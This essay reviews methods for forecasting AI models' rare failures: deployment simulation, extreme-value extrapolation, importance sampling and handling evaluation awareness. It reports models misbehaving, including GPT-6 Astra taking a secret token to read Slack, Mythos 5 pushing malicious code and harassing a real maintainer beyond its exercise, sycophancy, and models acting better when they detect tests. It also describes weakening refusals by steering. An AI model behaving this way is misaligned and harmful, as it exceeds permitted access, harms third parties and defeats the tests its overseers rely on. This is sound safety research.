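These predictions are surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two or three years old and had the wrong mix of topics. The average error was much smaller than a bound based on Γ would have been, presumably because most common failures occur across many kinds of conversation.

An error factor of 2.44 is still large. If a model misbehaved 50 times in 100,000 responses, an auditor might report about 20 or about 120. Estimates this accurate can separate common problems from rare ones, but often can't show whether a new model is better than the last. Recent private records, which only the developer has, are most valuable for that comparison.

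An outside auditor would face other obstacles. Many of the deception graders need the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't publish in full. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though not by a statistically significant amount. The auditor would also need access to the model before release, and couldn't check the forecasts afterwards because the real rates are private. WildChat may predict OpenAI's models unusually well because its conversations were with OpenAI's models. Only other developers can test that, by comparing WildChat forecasts with their own logs.

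Developers could also let auditors inspect private evaluations directly. Transluce, a research organisation, described a six-week trial of this approach in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices, assess the company's internal alignment evaluations and report to the public.

### Later releases

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation, but its later reports show that the forecasts are hard to keep checking. In April 2026, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in its estimates for GPT-5.5. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had produced false positives for fabricated facts. By July, when it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates, so the method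 went untested on a second release.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI compared simulated rates with each other instead of with rates from real use. The earlier study shows why this helps. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in real use but 37.6 in a simulation with its own traffic. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which looks like a big improvement on GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 but is almost no change from the simulated 37.6. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4.

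The comparison predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories. The simulation had become more realistic, and when GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

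In September, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither model was flagged at severity 4. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000.

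A difference of 34 to 73 on identical tasks is too large to be chance. But OpenAI identified misalignment by reading the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning there. Some of the fall could therefore be misalignment that OpenAI didn't detect. This is less of a worry for actions that are visible without the chain of thought, such as deleting someone's data. The simulator was also less convincing than in the earlier study, with the judge choosing the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

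OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, cites this simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The system card treats it mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero in a test with a planted target, but only by a factor of two to three in more realistic settings. A developer who relied only on the planted-target test would have greatly overestimated the improvement in ordinary work.

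By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's regular methods, along with monitoring during training and internal use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar practice at the bank Nubank, which simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to improve its agents but relies on live tests to decide what to deploy, so its work doesn't test whether simulation can predict failure rates. No large AI developer other than OpenAI appears to have published forecasts of this kind together with the rates it later observed.

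## Can failures too rare for testing be forecast?

OpenAI's deployment simulations couldn't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion queries a day, a failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times a day. Researchers have two main ways to estimate the probability of rarer failures. One is to measure how close a model comes to failing in tests and extrapolate. The other is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. Both have worked in experiments, but only for queries from a source that the researchers could sample.

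### Rare inputs and rare responses

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the model responds badly to an input only once in many tries. If a kind of query makes up a share s of traffic and the model fails on it with probability p, a product with a billion queries a day has s × p × 1 billion failures of that kind. Very different values can give the same total:

| Share of queries | Chance that a response fails | Failures per day |
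|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

In the first case, a tester who found one of the rare inputs would see the failure immediately. In the last case, the tester could use any input but would need millions of responses to see the failure.

Safety tests often sample only one response to each prompt, so they provide little information about rare responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Some of this increase could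 be due to errors by the model that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, that alone would make 63% of requests look unsafe. But only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from a test in which none may have occurred. Their method has four steps:

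1. For each of m test queries, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This usually requires many responses per query. If the behaviour is a fixed sentence, the researchers can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean higher risk.
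3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that only one query in n exceeds is

ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). (The paper's own formula has the opposite sign for b, apparently a misprint.)

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these maximums follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is almost straight at high scores. They expect this type because of a loose analogy with how models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is that the lines fit.

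Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. One response to each query would almost certainly have shown no failures. For simplicity, draw the line through just those two points, treating them as the values that one query in 1,000 and one in 100 exceed. Between them, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is division by 1.5. Because the line is straight in ψ, every further tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5 again:

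| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | fails 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The same line gives the share of queries that fail more often than some threshold. Here, about one query in 2.4 billion would fail at least half the time. The developer can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, a million queries that each fail 1 time in 100,000 have a better than 99.99% chance of producing at least one failure.

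### Accuracy on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when estimating the chance of any failure. They describe these forecasts as spanning up to three orders of magnitude.

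They compared their forecasts with a log-normal alternative, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the typical errors, as the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low:

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of any failure | 20 | 300 |

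The log-normal method does badly because ordinary queries determine the shape of its curve. It underestimated the riskiest query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. A typical error of a factor of 50 is still large, but more test queries reduced it. When 900 test queries were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

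Most of these tests measured the probability of one prepared sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Of the forecasts, 75% were right about whether any query would elicit that keyword more than half the time.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tested its method on 100,000 system prompts written for assistants in different jobs, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Its summary reports an average error of 0.05 in the probability of the worst answer, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include questions on which the test had already found a system prompt that made the bad answer likely. On the other questions, where a developer would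 need a forecast, the paper's method had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The assumption held in the experiments because the researchers split one collection of queries into two parts. Jones and colleagues hope that past use or a small beta test can provide representative queries, but they didn't study changes in the distribution, and they accept that attackers may adapt to a model. The slope of the line depends on the queries as well as the model. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that it may mostly reflect how much the prompts in a collection differ in harmfulness. A line fitted to one collection might therefore be badly wrong for another, even for the same model.

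### Why forecasts err high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into three main parts.

The first is noise in the top scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as one that 1 query in 1,001 exceeds, but the true figure, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is plotted at about 1 in 100, much closer to its true figure of about 1 in 105. The points therefore cover too narrow a range of rarity, and the line through them is too steep. This happens with any model when the line uses ten points. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract that describes the same analysis, calls overestimation the safety-favorable direction.

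The second part is curvature. The forecast is too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster.

The third part appears when the test misses a rare kind of query with a high failure rate, and it always makes the forecast too low. In the worked example, suppose the model fails half the time on a kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The forecast would still put the failure rate of the riskiest query in 100,000 at 1 in 60. But those 100,000 queries would include about ten of the missing kind, so the forecast would be about 30 times too low.

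The forecasts' tendency to err high is not a dependable safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms or lead auditors to look in the wrong place.

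### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to suit the forecast. At each training step, they divide a large set of tasks at random into a small set that plays the part of the test and a larger one that plays the part of deployment. They fit the line to the first set and compare it with the highest scores in the second. The training loss is

L = Σ_j w_j (forecast_j − actual_j)²

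where j = 1 is the highest deployment score, j = 2 the next, and so on. The weights w_j make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally.

A model could reduce this loss by becoming predictably worse. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore lets a score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

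In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user messages were attempts to extract it. About 0.3% of the messages were attacks optimised by an algorithm, so a test set of 44 messages usually contained no optimised attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't seen. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the risk scores, reduced the error less than sixfold.

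The second experiment used an agent that had to cross a simulated grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new loss reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent to do the task better reduced it 15-fold. After a further correction to each forecast, the reductions were 52-fold with the new loss and 26-fold with the task training.

The password result is less useful than it sounds, because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving a risk too small to need an accurate forecast. A version of the method that changed the model much less reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. Both versions need examples of the rare inputs during training, so a developer who hasn't collected any can't use them.

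### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for each query, which is expensive to measure when bad responses are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model. This is importance sampling, applied to responses instead of inputs. For a query c, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ [ p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c) ] × h(x_i)

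Here x_1 to x_k are responses from the less safe version. For each response, q is its probability under that version, p is its probability under the real model, and h is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model responds harmfully 1 time in 10,000. A sample of 500 of its responses has only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Now suppose the less safe version gives 100 harmful responses out of 500, and the real model is on average 0.0005 times as likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the real model is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

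Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then removing part of that direction to weaken refusals. They choose settings that keep this version close enough to the real model for stable estimates, for example by switching back to the real model after the first part of a response.

The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it reportedly estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts. But the ordinary estimates came from 10,000 responses per query, which would contain only one failure on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases.

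The estimate can also miss failures that the less safe version rarely produces. Suppose half of the real model's harmful responses are of a type that the less safe version produces with a probability of 1 in a million. A sample of 500 responses from the less safe version would almost certainly contain none of that type, so the estimate would usually be about half the true rate.

Rewording a query can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk across a whole topic.

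The researchers also used the estimates for 30% of these reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. However, they split the queries at random, so different wordings of almost every question probably ended up in both groups. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would work on questions about a new subject.

Other methods save more samples, though on different tasks. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer samples to identify which prompts would ever produce a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the less safe version by adjusting its weights, so they can start without examples of the rare response.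 For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, they report an average gain of more than 800-fold over ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. Those events were the appearance of particular tokens, which is much easier to define than harm.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses partly written responses and gives more computation to those that seem more likely to turn harmful, without using a second model. The gain was only about twofold on one prompt, but the samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When the researchers widened their definition, methods tuned to the old one gave estimates about 60% too low, while the new method's estimates stayed within 15%.

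Deliberately producing failures can itself be dangerous, especially if the model is an agent with access to live systems.

### A method from physics

Physicists and chemists have long had to simulate events that almost never happen. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adapt one of their techniques, transition path sampling. The program starts with a complete response, cuts it at some point and lets the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen score. Repeating this many times samples from

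p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)

where p(x) is the model's own probability for a response x, φ(x) is the score, and λ sets how strongly the program favours extreme values. Dorman and colleagues run the program with several values of λ and combine the results to recover the probabilities under the original model.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested this approach on a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would write something very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to find responses with properties that should occur about once in 100 trillion samples. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 million times as many generations to produce one on average.

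Nobody could check that figure by ordinary sampling. Dorman and colleagues found that their estimates for the rarest responses might still change substantially with longer runs, though they thought the order of magnitude was probably right. Yang and colleagues tried the technique on events whose probabilities they knew, and it found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were promoting a competing method, but their result fits a limit that Dorman and colleagues acknowledge. The search needs a score that changes gradually as a response gets closer to the rare event. Readability can be scored this way, but a check for whether an agent deleted a database has only two possible results.

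Many of the rare responses had a high reading age because they repeated a syllable dozens of times, which made very long words. One might not expect this from a story too hard for children. A developer using this method to look for harm would need to read the responses it found.

### Kinds of query that nobody has sampled

All these methods start from queries that somebody already has. Importance sampling can estimate how often the model fails on a given query. An extreme-value forecast can use a source of queries, such as last month's traffic or an automated attacker, to estimate how bad the worst of the next million will be. *SCARCE* (2026) makes the dependence on a source explicit by estimating jailbreak risk under a stated threat model.

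None of these methods can measure how common a kind of query is if it never appears in the sample. Suppose a developer samples a million queries and finds none of a certain kind. By the 3/n rule, that kind could still make up 3 in a million queries, or 3,000 of a billion queries a day. The model would then fail 3,000 times a day if it always fails on them, or about once every three days if it fails 1 time in 10,000. Once someone has written an example, importance sampling can help distinguish these two cases, because the probability that a query elicits a failure depends only on the model and the query. But it can't lower the limit of 3,000 queries a day, which holds only while traffic keeps coming from the same distribution as the sample.

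Better extrapolation wouldn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a model's behaviour on ordinary queries may reveal very little about its behaviour on unusual ones, in which case no forecast based only on ordinary queries can work. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and yet, in a large enough deployment, differ by any amount in their worst scores. A change in traffic that a developer's statistical tests would miss could therefore make a forecast useless. ARC's estimates from the weights have the same problem, because they also need a distribution of inputs.

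Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as real queries arrive. New kinds of query would then enter the forecast soon after people began sending them, if they were common enough to appear in the developer's sample.

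## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

A model can treat a test differently from real use only if the inputs differ, which they usually do in small ways. A test might read like an exam question or ask for a file with a generic name. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

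### Why more tests don't help

Suppose a model fails on a share a of the inputs it takes for tests and a share b of the inputs it takes for real use. If it recognises a share t of tests and mistakes a share f of real inputs for tests, then

failure rate in tests = ta + (1 − t)b

failure rate in use = fa + (1 − f)b

Suppose the model never fails when it thinks it is in a test and fails 1 time in 100 otherwise (b). If it recognises 99% of tests (t) and mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests (f), it fails on 1 in 10,000 tests but on 95 in 10,000 real inputs. Running a million more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, not the rate in real use. If the model recognises every test, the results contain no information about b.

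A detail as trivial as a file name can reveal a test. The file name makes almost no difference to a coding task, but here it could change the failure rate 95-fold. Inputs without the detail are also 95 times as common in use as in tests, so Γ is at least 95. If every test has the detail, Γ has no finite value. Srivastava's bound for passive testers also applies if we treat the absence of any sign of a test as the trigger.

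### Recognising a test when asked

A model may recognise a test if asked, but never raise the possibility unprompted. It may also raise the possibility and behave no differently. Only a difference in behaviour affects the failure rate, but the ability to recognise a test is much easier to measure.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models sort tests from real use. The models' best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, as reported in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5.

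Such scores can mislead if one model wrote the test transcripts and another wrote the real ones, because a detector could do well by recognising the writer. *EvalDetectBench* corrects for this. Williams and colleagues avoided the problem in their deployment simulation study by using GPT-5.2 to generate every transcript. They gave each one to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. In each group of ordinary tests, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Some of the tests were private, so familiarity with published benchmarks can't explain the result.

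According to the detector's reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments. So the detector seems to have recognised exercises in general, whoever set them.

The detector also had an easier job than a model in the middle of a task, since it saw the whole transcript and was asked whether it came from a test. But a model trained specifically to detect tests might have done better.

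Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models, and the best probe for each scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from deployment prompts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models develop this distinction without explicit training, and that they may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. Neither result shows that the models use the distinction, because a probe can succeed just by detecting a difference in format.

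### Raising it unprompted

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it (Nolan, 2025, *'I think you're testing me'*). Williams and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. The rate in real conversations was 0.018%. The monitor found no such cases in tests of capability, such as maths and coding, although the detector had recognised nearly all of those as tests.

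A second monitor looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee its work. It found this in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, because a model can think about what a grader wants without considering whether the task is real.

Later OpenAI models seem to be more aware of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its highlights. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, performed about as well on most alignment tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought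 monitoring in some tests.

Similar scores are hard to interpret when awareness of testing has risen. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He could be right, but the scores would fit equally well if the model's behaviour in use hadn't changed. Fewer mentions of testing wouldn't be reassuring either, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI had already warned in its GPT-6 Astra system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

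### Acting on it

Williams and colleagues also used monitors to judge whether awareness of being tested affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The monitors found such an effect more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but they based their judgments only on the model's written reasoning.

More evidence comes from a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

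To find out how common this was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded how often its reasoning stated that its tool results were made up, which they were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were made up |
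|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, so the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high for this reason. The low figures for recent Anthropic models could be too low, because a model may hold back when it thinks someone is testing its alignment, and these models suspected this far more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment. GPT-5.5's zero doesn't prove restraint either, since it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking.

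Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time. An evaluator who measured only whether the model could recognize the test when asked would have greatly overestimated how often the idea came up during the task.

### Telling the model that its target is real

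During the original incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with different information.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that called real people simulated. They then made as many as 16 more edits to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue. Another model wrote the tool responses, so nobody was at risk.

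The edits didn't lower the rate of attacks. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is at least about 89%, with 95% confidence. The edits did change its answers to direct questions. With about four edits in place, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. A section headed DO NOT ATTACK worked much better than information about the target, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

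Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

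The original attack was on a real person, and evidence that changed Mythos 5's answers about the target didn't stop the attack. These findings complicate the view that models misbehave only when they think a scenario is fictional. If that view were right, developers could largely ignore bad behaviour in a test whenever the model had said it was in a simulation.

A model may also conclude that a target is fictional partly because that conclusion lets it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured "simulated". Mythos 5 often pointed to a file called CLAUDE.md in the project, although human programmers who use Claude commonly have one. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, which was correct. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching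 conclusions that let them finish the task, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training process.

The replay results warrant caution because the replays were themselves simulations, and Mythos 5 may not have believed the edited summary. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it took in the new information, but they may not show what it believed while working on an unfinished task. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

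Even if a model misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real, it can make that mistake in actual use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In earlier work, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made fewer harmful choices when a scenario was fictional, which also contradicts the simple view that models misbehave only when they think nothing is real.

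### Making tests look like real use

One remedy is to remove the signs of a test, as deployment simulation does by replaying real conversations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of awareness were then within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real traffic. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. If a model failed only on inputs that the detector did not label as tests, the simulation would underestimate its failure rate by at most 9%, while the ordinary tests would underestimate it by a factor of at least 86.

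This is a big improvement, but it has been shown only for the cues the detector used. A more capable model might notice something that GPT-5.2 missed. The comparison also used GPT-5.2's own recent conversations. A developer testing a new model has to use conversations from an older one, and the new model might infer that it is being tested because the replies aren't in its own style.

Realistic inputs are also hardest to provide where a model's awareness of being tested matters most. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to attack someone or deceive its developers, so testers have to invent situations in which it could. GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested in tests of this kind. The most realistic setting for an agent is a live system, but the UK institute's incident showed that testing in one can be dangerous, and Anthropic says that the institute no longer enables internet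 access by default. Even a fully realistic test would not expose a model that misbehaves only after seeing evidence testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### Changing what the model represents

The other remedy is to leave the test unchanged and alter the model's internal activity. Once a probe has found a direction that separates tests from real use, researchers can subtract it from that activity as the model runs, much as Angell and colleagues did to weaken refusals. This technique is called steering. Ideally, the model would then treat every test as real use, and its failure rate would be b.

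If the model fails more often after steering, its recognition of the test may have been preventing failures. But steering may also have damaged the model, or changed something else that the same direction represents, such as how formal the task is. Researchers can check for general damage by steering with the same strength along random directions, but this won't show whether the chosen direction also represents something else.

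If failures don't rise, the result is just as ambiguous. Recognising a test may have no effect on the model's behaviour, or the model may represent that recognition in some other way that the steering didn't change. A probe with a score of 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs of prompts in the wrong order, so the direction it finds could easily be incomplete. Researchers could check whether the steered model still identifies tests when asked, though Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its actions.

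## Can a model be kept to the inputs it was tested on?

If test results hold only for inputs like the ones tested, a developer could try to keep all other inputs away from the model. This is appealing because ordinary use can reveal problems that testing missed, as it did within days of two chatbot releases.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testing began in late summer 2022, when red teams tried to get harmful responses from GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, with no added safeguards. Experts later attacked the product itself in many rounds, and other testers looked for faults without hostile intent. Microsoft also partly automated its measurements. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the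 results.

Users then held much longer conversations than Microsoft had planned for. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described talking to the chatbot for more than two hours. Fortune (2023) reported that it declared its love for him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or drift into a tone its designers hadn't intended. People were also using it for social entertainment, which the company "didn't fully envision".

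Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is too strong, because testers can talk to a chatbot for two hours in a lab. But they would have needed to realise that length mattered, and length is only one of countless ways conversations vary. The company's review made the more defensible claim that the work can't be done "solely in the lab".

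Microsoft responded by restricting the inputs. It capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and users at 50 turns a day. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, so most people lost little. Software could enforce the cap perfectly by counting turns, and no wording could get a user past it. Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns. By March 25 it was 20, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), so conversations could again reach lengths at which trouble had appeared.

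### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The company had run automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and hands-on checks by experts. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of real users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

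The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said it felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old model the next day. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

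Bing's testers had tried too few long conversations, but OpenAI's A/B test used real conversations with real users, so the inputs were about right. The mistake was in the loss, because OpenAI measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery. Keeping the model to the inputs it was tested on wouldn't have prevented this failure.

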